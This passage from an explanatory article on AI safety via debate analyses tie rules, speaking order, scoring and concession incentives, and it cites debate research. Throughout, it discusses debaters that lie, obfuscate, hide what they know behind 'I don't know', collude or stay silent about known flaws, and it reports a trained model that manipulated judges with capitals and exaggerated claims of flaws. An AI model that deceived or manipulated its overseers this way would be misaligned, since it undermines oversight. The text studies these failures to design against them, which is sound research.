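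Concessions are also less informative than the rules imply. When a debate ends because the debaters have conceded every remaining objection, the judge is told that each one would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues are "pretty sure" that this is wrong. Suppose an honest debater has an 80% chance of winning if she concedes a bad objection, but only a 75% chance if she contests it, because the whole debate would then depend on that objection. She should concede, and the judge will then treat a bad objection as a good one.

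### Trusting a claim as far as the debate could test it

Christiano answered Demski's question with a rule that depends on how many rounds remain. If none remain, the judge makes its best guess from what the debaters have said. If some remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate one round shorter.

In the list example, how far the judge should trust a sum depends on how many rounds are left. With no rounds left, it should trust only sums of two numbers, which it can check itself. If Alice says "the last four numbers come to 41" and the debate ends there, the judge should ignore her claim. With one round left, it can also trust an unchallenged sum of four numbers, because Bob could have exposed a false one by making Alice split it into pairs. Each extra round doubles how many numbers such a sum can cover, so nine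 rounds are enough for 1,024 numbers, although the judge still adds only one pair.

Under this rule, Christiano says, a debater who gives reasons beats an opponent who neither challenges them nor gives any. The reasons may be false early in training, but opponents will learn to challenge false reasons, which will then stop working.

Demski still worried about arguments that never reach anything checkable. Alice might say that the first half comes to 51 because the total is 92 and the second half is 41, and that the total is 92 because the halves are 51 and 41. If the circle is too long for the debate, Bob can't trace all of it. Christiano replied that when no rounds remain, the judge shouldn't accept "X because of Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge should stay unsure of X and of everything that rests on it. A circular argument ends in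 claims nobody has checked, so the judge should put little trust in it, while an argument for the true sum can end in a pair of numbers that the judge can add.

This is the best of the five rules for the list because it makes the judge's trust depend on what Bob could have done. Its implications for other questions are less clear. Christiano notes that even after training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by arguing about the claim for the remaining rounds. He says the open research question is what to infer from this, though at the time he did not think the lack of a precise rule was the main obstacle to progress.

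### A judge who says what they think

Kosoy defended honest judging. If the debaters learn too little from wins and losses at first, she would give them more training data, such as records of human debates or long observation of how people behave. This could help because a system that can predict people in general can also predict a judge.

Kosoy also prefers yes-or-no questions with assigned sides, so that the judge has no reason to expect either debater to be right. Demski agreed that this largely removes his objection. But assigning sides also means that Alice, the first debater, can't choose her opening answer. Kosoy granted that when debaters choose their own answers, the problem can return even if both have the same role, because a judge who is used to good answers may stop examining the arguments.

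This stems from a disagreement about what debate is for. Kosoy is thinking of answers that an AI finds much faster than a person, but that a person could fully understand once they were explained. Honest judging suits these answers because the judge can see the whole case. The list is different because a short debate can't show the judge every addition, and Christiano cares mainly about questions like it.

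Demski later moved closer to Kosoy. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he finds it strange for a judge to accept claims about huge computations until someone disproves them. His judge assesses each claim on its merits and assumes nothing about what the debaters could have shown. Debate then protects the judge from bad arguments but doesn't let it settle questions too large for it to check, such as the choice between 91 and 92. In the terms of the 2018 paper, this reduces what debate can decide from PSPACE to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them.

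### One flaw is enough

A debate that follows a single path needs both the ban on switching answers and a rule that Alice loses if Bob refutes one of her claims, even if he ignores the others.

Competitive debating penalises debaters who leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, but AI debate does not. Irving and colleagues expect judges to find this difference unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull point, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The researchers would tell judges to punish misleading statements even when this leaves the original question unanswered, whereas a judge who simply votes for the likelier answer would not do so.

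The rule is right for sums, where one false part undermines the total. It is too harsh on an argument that combines many pieces of weak evidence, because some of them will be wrong even if the conclusion is true. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence.

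Barnes and Christiano found that confidence levels also require a different way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever is closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one if the claim is true, but about 5.3 points less if it is false. On average the honest debater scores nearly 0.09 points higher, so Barnes and Christiano train the debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

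In a 2018 experiment, an honest AI player won more often when its opponent could not switch answers. Irving and colleagues gave two AI players a picture of a handwritten digit, and the players took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. One player argued for the true digit, and the other lied. With four pixels revealed in total, the honest player won 59.7% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. It won 85.2% of the time when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the liar only needs some false digit to fit the revealed pixels at the end.

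### Who gets the last word

In the same experiment, making both sides commit to an answer removed most of the advantage of moving last, at least in this game. Without commitment, the honest player won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second, a difference of about 17 percentage points. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%, a difference of about three points.

In ordinary language the last speaker can also say something false. Demski asked why the debaters should know when the debate will end. If they do, they can use the last turn for statements that nobody has time to refute, and the turn before it for statements that nobody can refute in one turn. He suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance after every turn, so that each statement faces the same expected amount of scrutiny.

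Christiano rejected random endings because he thought debate wouldn't work with them. This may be because many debates would end too soon. Testing a sum of 1,024 numbers takes nine rounds, and a debate with a 10% chance of ending after each round would last that long only 39% of the time. If the length is fixed, the judge can give no credit to late claims that would need further support.

Demski's later proposal, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, keeps the random ending but changes the scores. A debater gains one point for what looks like a decisive refutation of the previous statement, and the opponent loses two. Suppose Alice can answer a sound objection with a false one that Bob will refute if he gets another turn, and the debate ends before then with probability *p*. She gains one point and expects to lose 2(1 − *p*), so lying raises her expected score only if *p* is above one half.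 With a one-point penalty, lying would raise it for any *p* above zero. After Shah's objection about convincing replies, Demski conceded that he had little argument for preferring these scores to zero-sum ones.

The 2019 format also reduces the problem by having both debaters write their arguments at the same time and then their objections at the same time, so neither speaks last within a round. Barnes and colleagues were also concerned about the advantage of speaking first. A dishonest debater who sets out the question can divide it up in a misleading way, after which each of the debater's claims may be true. In their early debates, honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such a case than when they could present one of their own.

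### Paying to continue

Someone also has to decide which disputed claim to examine next. If a randomly selected debater chooses, Alice can return to the same question whenever she is selected, and the debate may never reach a pair that the judge can add. To solve this, Barnes and Christiano had both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one would, that debater gives up the points and chooses the next claim. If both would, one of them is picked at random, and if neither would, the debate ends.

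In the list example, Bob takes only two penalties to get from 92 down to 17 and 12, and he gains far more from winning than he loses to them. Alice takes a penalty each time she repeats the same circular argument, and she never gets closer to a claim the judge will accept.

The penalty for contesting a claim also lets the judge interpret Bob's silence more precisely. If Bob would lose 2% of the value of a win by contesting a claim, and he declines, he presumably thinks he has less than a 2% chance of changing the result. That could be because the claim is true, or because the argument is obfuscated, as when Alice defends the claim that RSA-2048 is prime. The judge can therefore infer that Bob doubts he can show a flaw, but not that he believes the claim.

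The judge could stop treating the lack of a challenge as support for a claim. Anthropic (2023) describes a framework in which a debate can end undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing case, partly to protect against obfuscated arguments. The reward for an undecided debate then affects whether debaters raise objections. In an example from Kovařík that Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but does better to stay silent if it makes both sides lose. In that case, the judge hears no objection to a claim that one of the debaters knows is false.

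## Ties, copied answers and what the second debater does

The 2018 rules allow Bob to give the same answer as Alice, but Irving and colleagues don't say who wins if he does. If Alice opens with the truth and Bob repeats it, the judge must still name a winner but can't do so by comparing their answers. The rule for these ties determines whether Alice gains anything by telling the truth.

### Three rules for a tie

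Suppose that Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own, that only one answer is true, and that it beats any different answer. If Alice lies, Bob gives the true answer and wins. If she tells the truth, he would lose by disagreeing, so his best option is to repeat her answer and accept the result set by the tie rule.

| Who wins if the answers match | Value of the truth to Alice | Value of a lie to Alice | Bob's best reply to the truth |
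|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | None, since he loses whatever he says |
| A coin decides | ½ | 0 | Repeat it |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | Repeat it |

If Bob wins ties, he can win every debate by repeating Alice's answer, whether it is true or false. He therefore has no reason to look for flaws in it, and Alice has no reason to tell the truth, even though the truth beats every lie.

Alice has a stronger incentive to be honest if she wins ties than if a coin decides them. If the truth beats the best lie in 70% of debates, she wins at most 30% by lying, because Bob can reply with the truth. By telling the truth, she wins 70% if ties go to her and 50% if a coin decides them, since Bob would then copy her answer. Honesty therefore gains her 40 percentage points under the first rule and 20 under the second. If she won fewer than 30% of ties, Bob would do best to copy whatever she said, and she would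 gain nothing by telling the truth.

A judge could unintentionally favour Bob in ties. Two debaters with the same answer can still compete over who explains it better, because the suggested instruction is to reward the most useful true statement. If Bob speaks last, he can repeat Alice's best points and add one of his own. If this usually wins, the judge is in effect giving ties to Bob.

Sornwanee avoids the problem by letting agents who agree both succeed. In his model, a debate takes place only if the answers differ, and repeating a correct answer is not penalized. One of his results, for questions with two possible answers, is that the correct answer is an agent's only optimal choice as long as no more than half of the agents have chosen the wrong one. The first agent therefore answers correctly, and the others do the same. The drawback is that the game is no longer zero-sum.

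### Whether Bob has to lie

Demski and Kosoy disagreed about what honest play in debate would look like because they used different tie rules. Demski gave ties to the first debater. Once Alice, who goes first, has given the best answer, Bob can win only with a different one, so he has to find a plausible lie. Kosoy proposed that the judge pick the answer more likely to be true and toss a coin if neither is clearly more likely. Bob can then repeat Alice's true answer and win half the time, so both debaters should be honest.

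Kosoy also suggested a version without a coin. The judge states a probability that each answer is correct, and each debater's reward is the probability for its own answer minus the probability for its opponent's. If Alice's true answer gets 0.9 and Bob's lie gets 0.2, she receives 0.7 and he receives −0.7. If he repeats her answer, both receive 0.

With Kosoy's coin, Bob does worse by disagreeing with a true answer than by repeating it, which fits the 2018 hope that both debaters are honest in every Nash equilibrium, at least in their answers. If ties go to Alice instead and the truth always wins, Bob loses whether he repeats her true answer or lies, so he lies in some equilibria. If lies sometimes win, he strictly prefers to lie, because repeating her answer always loses.

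Giving ties to Alice also removes most of the advantage that Irving and colleagues saw in a game where "no one is forced to lie". Bob can still agree with her, but if her opening answer is true, he can win only by fooling the judge.

This may not matter if developers keep only Alice's opening answer. Shah said in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that the first debater would still be usable even if the second did whatever it took to win. Kenton and colleagues also accept a Bob who lies. But when one model plays both roles, as Irving and colleagues suggest, training it to win as Bob also trains it to construct convincing lies.

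Demski saw another problem with a game in which Bob is supposed to lie. If developers had a tool that could detect when a model was working out how to mislead people, they would want to penalise this during training. The penalty might prevent Bob from learning to play at all.

### When both debaters answer at once

Bob can't copy Alice's answer if they choose at the same time, although they may still choose the same one. Kovařík and Carey analyse this one-shot game, using the expected result of each argument as the payoff. They randomise who argues first and treat the debaters alike, so swapping the debaters' answers swaps their payoffs. This gives a symmetric zero-sum game that can be written as a matrix.

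In the example below, the truth wins 80% of debates against Lie 1 and 60% against Lie 2, and Lie 1 wins 70% against Lie 2. Each entry is the row player's chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Matching answers give 0 because both sides are equally likely to win.

| Own answer | Opponent gives the truth | Opponent gives Lie 1 | Opponent gives Lie 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
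| **Lie 1** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Lie 2** | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Telling the truth guarantees a debater a score of at least 0, and any strategy that sometimes lies loses on average to an opponent who always tells the truth. The only equilibrium is therefore that both debaters tell the truth, even though Lie 1 would do better than the truth against someone who always gave Lie 2. Demski had expected debaters who answer at the same time to vary their answers, since two matching answers can't produce a winner. He dropped this objection for cases where the worse answer loses, because a debater would rather draw than lose.

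The result changes if Lie 2 beats the truth 60% of the time. The entry for the truth against Lie 2 becomes −0.2, and the reverse becomes 0.2. The truth now beats Lie 1, Lie 1 beats Lie 2 and Lie 2 beats the truth, as in rock, paper, scissors. In equilibrium, each debater gives the truth with probability 1/3, Lie 1 with probability 1/6 and Lie 2 with probability 1/2. Debaters still sometimes give Lie 1, although it loses to the truth 80% of the time, because it usually beats Lie 2.

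If Alice has to answer first and Bob sees her answer, she should still always tell the truth in this second example. Against Bob's best reply, she loses 0.2 on average if she tells the truth, 0.6 if she gives Lie 1 and 0.4 if she gives Lie 2. The truth is her best opening, but Bob then replies with Lie 2 and wins 60% of the time. So the opening answer can be reliable even when the winning answer usually isn't. If Lie 2 instead beat the truth 75% of the time, she would lose 0.5 on average by telling the truth, so she would open with Lie 2.

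Giving ties to Alice also works badly when the debaters answer at the same time. If the original matrix were changed to give Alice 1 instead of 0 whenever the answers matched, Bob would try to avoid her answer and she would try to match his, even if she expected him to lie. In equilibrium, she would tell the truth only about 58% of the time, and he would tell it one time in seven. Demski's tie rule therefore needs Alice to commit to her answer first, which also lets the judge expect her to be right.

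### The advantage of going first or second

The order in which debaters argue can matter as much as the order in which they answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found little difference between debates with alternating and simultaneous turns, but its judge models often favoured an answer because of its position. Carro and colleagues found that their judge models favoured the argument they saw first in simultaneous debates, while earlier work had found a preference for the second speaker in sequential debates. Among Llama judges that began with a false belief, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 45.8% when the argument for the true statement came first, but did not rise when it came second.

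*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a large advantage for the first speaker. Judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the experimenters had not tried to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, though this sample had only 72 cases.

An advantage of this size can remove the incentive for honesty if Bob may copy Alice's answer. Suppose Alice always speaks first, a coin decides ties, and the 75% and 32% figures hold. Alice would win 75% of debates by telling the truth against a lie, and 68% by lying against the truth, since an honest Bob wins only 32% when he speaks second. Bob does better to copy whichever answer she gives, because a tie gives him a 50% chance of winning. Alice then also has a 50% chance, whether she tells the truth or lies.

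Randomising who speaks first restores some of the incentive. A true answer then beats a false one 53.5% of the time on average. Bob still repeats Alice's answer if it is true, but he now does better to correct it if it is false, so Alice wins 50% of the time with the truth and 46.5% with a lie. The gap is small because these judges were only slightly better than chance once the effect of order was averaged out, and changing the order doesn't make them more accurate.

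Irving and colleagues suggest three other remedies:

- The debaters could make each statement at the same time. This treats them equally, but the game may be noisier and harder to learn.
- They could hold two debates on the same question, with each going first once. The judge would then decide who did better overall, after reading twice as much.
- The disadvantaged side could receive bonus points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points to make up for moving second. This requires judges to give scores instead of only naming a winner, although averaging many noisy verdicts could serve the same purpose.

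Carro and colleagues recommend presenting arguments in both orders. The 2024 study found that doing so reduced the variation in results without changing their average, so random ordering was enough. Using both orders makes sense for an experimenter with a limited number of debates, who benefits from less variation, while a developer training on very many debates can rely on the average and use random ordering to halve the number of judgments.

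None of these remedies directly addresses the advantage Bob gets from tailoring his attack to Alice's answer. When Kenton and colleagues trained Gemini, Bob learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early experiments, accuracy collapsed when there was no limit on the length of his visible output. One of their debater prompts sets the limit at 150 words, not counting hidden reasoning. They worry that such a limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle but real flaw.

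The order effect can also be a sign of error in the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey describe a debate about whether the number of features present is odd. The judge thinks each feature is almost certainly absent, but all of them are present. Each feature a debater reveals flips the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, so the last speaker decides the result. In their model, if swapping the order can move the judge's final belief by 0.4, the worst error under optimal play is at least 0.2.

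A small order effect is not evidence that a debate finds the truth. In the earlier question about whether ten features are all present, the correct answer is yes, but the judge ends up giving yes a probability of 1 in 128 whoever speaks first.

### Learning when both debaters agree

Demski let Alice win ties mainly because he thought identical answers would leave the debaters with nothing to learn from. If one neural network plays both roles, it may give the same answer twice long before that answer is any good. Adding randomness may not help for long, because the network could learn to ignore it.

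Kosoy replied that a tie gives each debater 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so training still rewards a debater for finding something better. She granted that debaters who agree have no reason to attack each other's answers, so they may learn less from the debate.

Shah suggested discarding matching pairs and drawing new answers, or moving on to another question. A person or a separate model could decide whether two answers match. Suppose the network gives a particular wrong answer 99% of the time and the true answer 1% of the time. Two independent answers will differ about once in 50 attempts, and the true answer will win when they do. Producing 50 pairs of short answers may take less computation than one full debate. But if the network gives the true answer only once in a million attempts, about 500,000 pairs will match for each pair that differs.

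For such cases, Shah proposed importance sampling. Developers would pick different answers more often than the network does, then give those debates less weight to correct for this. He also suggested rewarding variety early in training and phasing the reward out. Phasing it out matters because rewarding disagreement can also reward lying. In the original matrix, replying to the truth with Lie 2 lowers a debater's reward by only 0.2, so a bonus above 0.2 for giving a different answer would make the lie worthwhile.

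Demski doubted that agreement showed training had finished, since the debaters might agree on a bad answer. The true answer might be too rare to find by resampling, and a network that did find it might not yet be able to defend it. But he accepted that some version of importance sampling would probably work. That weakens the case for giving ties to Alice, because a developer can create disagreement during training without making Bob lie to win.

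### Letting Bob concede

In a propose-and-attack debate, Bob doesn't give an answer, so he can't copy Alice's. He can agree with her only by conceding, which means losing because the game is zero-sum. So if Alice has told the truth, he loses nothing by trying a false objection first.

Under Demski's scoring, a debater gains one point for a refutation and loses two for being refuted. Conceding loses no points, so the second debater has a reason to stop arguing. The points add up over the whole debate. In Demski's example about the kitten, Bob, the second debater, objects that the owner might have to move, which gives him +1 and Alice −2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten, which gives her +1 and Bob −2. When Bob then concedes, each of them has −1. He would have done better to concede at the start, when his score was 0.

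Debaters who are already behind can still lose more by lying, whereas a debater who expects to lose a single final verdict has little reason to stop lying. Since neither debater has to lie, developers could penalise deceptive reasoning in both. Demski noted that this benefit disappears if Bob must offer an alternative answer before conceding, because Alice may already have taken the best one.

Kovařík argued that rewards must stay zero-sum, because almost any departure from this makes debaters choose between exposing flaws and protecting the total reward they share. He suggested testing a proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people. Irving and colleagues had given a similar reason for not rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could tell lies that agree with each other.

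Demski's scores do create such a shared interest. Two debaters who keep refuting each other both lose points over time, so both would do better by staying silent. Demski compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain at the other's greater expense. He thought people who feared collusion were treating the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate results, debaters may never learn to exchange favours.

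But Bob may stay silent even without any such exchange. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob has a sound objection, but she has a 60% chance of answering it with a convincing falsehood. If the debate ends there, Bob gains one point by objecting but loses 1.2 on average, so he concedes. Her lie stands and she loses nothing. If a single zero-sum verdict decided the debate instead, Bob would win 40% of the time by objecting and never by conceding, so he would object. Shah raised this problem, and Demski agreed that it was "really bad". The scheme works only if the chance of a convincing false reply is always below one half.

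Shah also argued that zero-sum rewards are enough if the chain of replies ends before the debate does, because an honest debater then makes the last effective argument. Demski had wanted his scores to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. That is a danger mainly when convincing false replies never run out, and Shah had already objected that no scoring rule can keep debaters honest in that case.

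Demski accepted that assuming false replies are merely harder to find than honest ones gave his proposal little support. If lies are hard enough to find, a dishonest debater will run out of them under zero-sum scoring too. He concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his scores to help.

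## True, best, vague and "I don't know" answers

According to the argument about openings, Alice chooses the answer that does best before the judge. That answer is true if, under good play, the judge's rulings favor some true answer over every false one. This is easy to picture for a question with one right answer, such as "How many primes are there up to 16?" Other questions have several true answers, only a probable one, or none.

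### Several true answers

"Six" and "fewer than a hundred" are both true answers to the question about primes. If the judge asks only whether an answer is true, Bob can't refute either one, so Alice gains nothing by being precise. If she sometimes miscounts, she does better to open with the vague answer.

Irving and colleagues already suggest telling the judge to look for the most *useful* true statement. Barnes and Christiano went further and stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because they found that standard too ambiguous. For example, France has no king, so it is unclear whether "The King of France is bald" counts as false. Their debaters argue about which of two answers is better. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge decides whether a claim together with an objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. If Bob objects to "fewer than a hundred" by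 saying that the number is six, he should win.

This rule can push Alice too far towards precision. Suppose she is asked when a manuscript was written. She is certain it dates from the fourteenth century and 60% confident it dates from the 1340s. The judge prefers the right decade to the right century, and the right century to a wrong decade. If the debate reveals the real date, "the 1340s" beats "the fourteenth century" 60% of the time. If the judge cared only about truth and tossed a coin between two true answers, "the 1340s" would win 30% of the time, and Alice would give the vague answer.

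But "the 1340s" would still be Alice's best choice if it had only a 51% chance of being right. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so she ignores how much worse a wrong decade is than a correct century. Irving and colleagues describe the same effect in Go, where a player who is behind may start a risky fight that lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. They suggest having the judge give graded scores. If the right decade earned 1 point, the right century 0.7 and a wrong decade nothing, Alice would name a decade only when she was more than 70% sure of it.

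The guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy doesn't extend easily to "best" answers, because Li and colleagues prove it for yes-or-no claims. "Alaska" could be turned into the claim that none of 200 other destinations is better, but the obvious way to break that claim down is into 200 comparisons that must all favour Alaska. Like the 99-step proof, this breakdown would be too sensitive to errors, and Alice would lose even if Alaska were the best choice. The original vacation debate avoids this problem because Bob has to name a better destination.

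### Claims that change their meaning

A vague claim can also help Alice defend a false answer if she changes its meaning when Bob attacks. Barnes and colleagues saw this in debates about physics problems. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step of an argument and the ice plus the air trapped inside it in another. Each step was true under one of these meanings, but neither meaning made both steps true.

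For a simpler case, suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. To support this, she claims there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob attacks the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7.

To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Alice when she makes a claim, and Bob can question that copy, which doesn't know what part of the argument he means to attack. He can ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, Alice has counted 5 twice. If it says no, there is only one prime in the second range. If different copies disagree, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. A copy may refuse to commit itself, but then Alice can't use the claim to support her answer.

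Debaters can also mislead using only true claims. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. Bob can debate that question instead of an individual claim.

Cross-examination creates a problem for an argument based on optimal play. Barnes and colleagues think that the game with cross-examination may have no equilibrium, in which case there is no optimal opening to predict. Each debater does best if its copies agree with each other but are unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

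### Stating a probability

The preference for a decade over a century is a mild case of a general problem with rewarding wins. A judge who picks the closer estimate favours overconfidence, as in the earlier example of 98% against 99.99%. Barnes and Christiano instead use the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the honest probability gives the highest expected score.

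If Alice gives a claim probability *q*, she scores ln *q* if it turns out true and ln(1 − *q*) if it turns out false. If its real chance of being true is *p*, her expected score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only when *q* = *p*, which is where the score peaks. The table shows what happens when *p* is 98%.

| Probability Alice states | Chance of being closer than a debater who says 98% | Expected score |
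|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | −0.149 |
| 98% | tie | −0.098 |
| 99% | 98% | −0.102 |
| 99.99% | 98% | −0.184 |
| 100% | 98% | minus infinity |

Each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum. Alice can't change Bob's score by changing her own estimate, so she does best by reporting her honest probability, whatever he says.

However, noisy training might not correct small exaggerations. Under the logarithmic rule, saying 99% instead of 98% lowers the expected score by only 0.004. Saying 99.99% lowers it by 0.086, but by only 0.0004 under the quadratic rule, which penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

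A harder problem is that nobody can look up whether the claim is true, so Alice has to be scored against the judge's verdict. Suppose Alice is 98% sure of the claim, and the judge gets it wrong 10% of the time, whether it is true or false. The chance that the judge calls it true is then 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 88.4%, and Alice gets the highest expected score by reporting that number. The scoring rule therefore rewards her for predicting the verdict honestly, which is the same as being honest about the claim only if the judge is reliable.

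Debate may require very reliable judgments. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out an honest argument about a physics problem. The largest gap between the debaters' confidence in any final claim was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

Probabilities for separate claims can also mislead when the claims depend on each other. Suppose Alice's false answer follows from two claims, A and B, if both are true. Bob knows that one of them is false, but not which. If he gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have him estimate how likely B is if A is true. He says 50% for A and 0% for B, which leaves no chance that both are true.

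Logarithms can also measure how strongly a debate format favours the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares the judge's belief in a truthful agent with its belief in a lying one. If these beliefs are 0.8 and 0.6, the truthful agent's advantage is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. This measure fits the argument about openings better than the judge's accuracy does, because Alice also compares what she would get for telling the truth with what she would get for lying.

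### Defending "I don't know"

Sometimes the honest answer is "I don't know", because nobody can settle the question in the time available. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if she successfully argues that her ignorance is justified, since "I don't know" would otherwise win on every question.

In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different for anyone to rank them with confidence. To defeat this claim, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't offset. She can offset it by naming an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't compare with it.

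Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which Max wants the final number to be high and Min wants it low. The debaters disagree about whether the result under best play is at most 4. Some lines of play last three moves, but the debate allows only two, with Max moving first.

- In one version, Min can end the game at 4 or lower whatever Max does. Min can therefore settle the question in two moves, and a claim of ignorance fails even though longer lines exist.
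- In another version, the result under best play is 5. Max moves to a position where Min must either end the game at 10 or continue into a line that needs a third move. Ending at 10 doesn't help Min, and continuing uses up the debate. Max has shown that two moves aren't enough to prove the exact result.

The debaters can test a claim of ignorance about a long board game in the same way. Alice says that 100 moves won't decide the game and plays to delay, while Bob tries to win within 100 moves.

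"I don't know" may be too easy to defend. Suppose Alice knows the answer to a question and can defend it successfully in 60% of debates. If she says "I don't know" instead, Bob has to settle the question himself, which he manages only 30% of the time. Alice then wins 70% of debates, so she does better by hiding what she knows.

A designer could make a successful claim of ignorance worth half a win to each side. Alice would then average 0.35 by claiming ignorance and 0.6 by answering, so she would answer. On a question where her best guess wins only 20% of debates and a claim of ignorance succeeds 90% of the time, she would average 0.45 by admitting ignorance and 0.2 by guessing, so she would admit it. Half a win works for both questions, but other questions might need a different reward.

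It would also be hard to tell whether the reward was set correctly. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if Alice claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice if she was guessing when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't win by saying so.

This rule is still needed when Alice answers with a probability. If nobody will ever reveal how a coin landed, the honest probability of heads is 50%, but there is no outcome to score it against. Alice can win only by persuading the judge that nobody in the debate can know more.

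### Questions with no true answer

If the only permitted answers to "Is the King of France bald?" are "yes" and "no", Alice can't open with a true answer. If Bob can defeat both, each is worth 0 and she may give either. If he can't, she will give whichever the judge finds more convincing, and training will reinforce that answer. Asking which answer is better helps only if debaters can give another answer, such as "France has no king". A designer who restricts the answers should therefore include one that rejects the question.

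Underspecified questions cause a similar problem. While preparing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues found that they could make a reasonable case for a second answer to some of their physics questions. Barnes and Christiano later added a question-definer, who tells the debaters what the question means. This person doesn't see the debate, so neither side's arguments can influence the definition. Outside an experiment, the person asking the question could define it, but they may not have decided what they mean in every case.

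Some moral questions may have no agreed true answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) sets up debates on such questions, with a judge whose assigned persona is likely to disagree with the debating model. The model then chooses which side to defend. If its only goal is to win, it should choose the side it can argue most persuasively to that judge, regardless of what it believes.

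### Revealing facts one at a time

Answers can also be more or less wrong. Feature debate, the toy model from Kovařík and Carey described earlier, covers this case because debaters answer with a number between 0 and 1. They then argue by revealing one fact at a time. A debater's reward is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

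The debaters choose their answers at the same time, and a coin flip determines who argues first. The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's belief, while the other tries to lower it. If both play optimally, the judge's final belief is at least as high when the debater with the higher answer argues second as when that debater argues first. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly these two beliefs and everything between them.

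Both orders are equally likely, so a debater does best with an answer that has the smallest total distance from the two beliefs. This total is the same for every answer between the two beliefs and larger for any answer outside that range.

Suppose a stairway light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The judge thinks each switch independently has a 10% chance of being up. Both are in fact up, so the light is off, and the correct probability that it is on is 0. Each debater can reveal one fact, which may be irrelevant.

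| Switches revealed | Judge's probability that the light is on |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| One, which is up | 90% |
| Both, which are up | 0% |

If the debater arguing for "on" goes first, she should reveal something irrelevant, because revealing one switch would let her opponent reveal the other. Her opponent should also avoid the switches, since revealing just one would raise the judge's belief in "on" to 90%, and the debate ends with that belief at 18%.

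If the debater arguing for "off" goes first, the debate ends at 90%. If he reveals a switch, his opponent leaves the other hidden. If he doesn't, she reveals one.

The optimal answers therefore run from 18% to 90%, and all of them are wrong, since the true answer is 0. A debater who gives the true answer loses 0.18 on average to an opponent who gives any answer in that range. If Alice always answers and argues first, and Bob sees her answer before choosing his, her best opening is the midpoint, 54%. Bob will choose whichever end of the range is further from her answer, and the midpoint minimizes that distance.

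If each debater has one more turn, the one arguing for "off" can reveal both switches in either order, so the judge always ends at 0 and the range shrinks to the true answer. This always happens when each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each debater is even one turn short, the error can be as large as 1. On some questions, it averages 1/2.

### When more turns help

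A single optimal answer isn't necessarily true. When each fact is independent evidence for or against a claim, the order of arguments makes no difference, so the range always shrinks to one number. Each debater reveals its strongest evidence first. The resulting number can still be badly wrong if one side has a few strong facts and the other has many weak ones.

Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that the answer is "yes". Two facts support "yes", and each multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. Ten facts support "no", and each halves those odds. Given all twelve facts, the odds of "yes" are 16 to 1,024, a probability of about 1.5%.

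| Turns each | Odds of "yes" at the end | Optimal answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |

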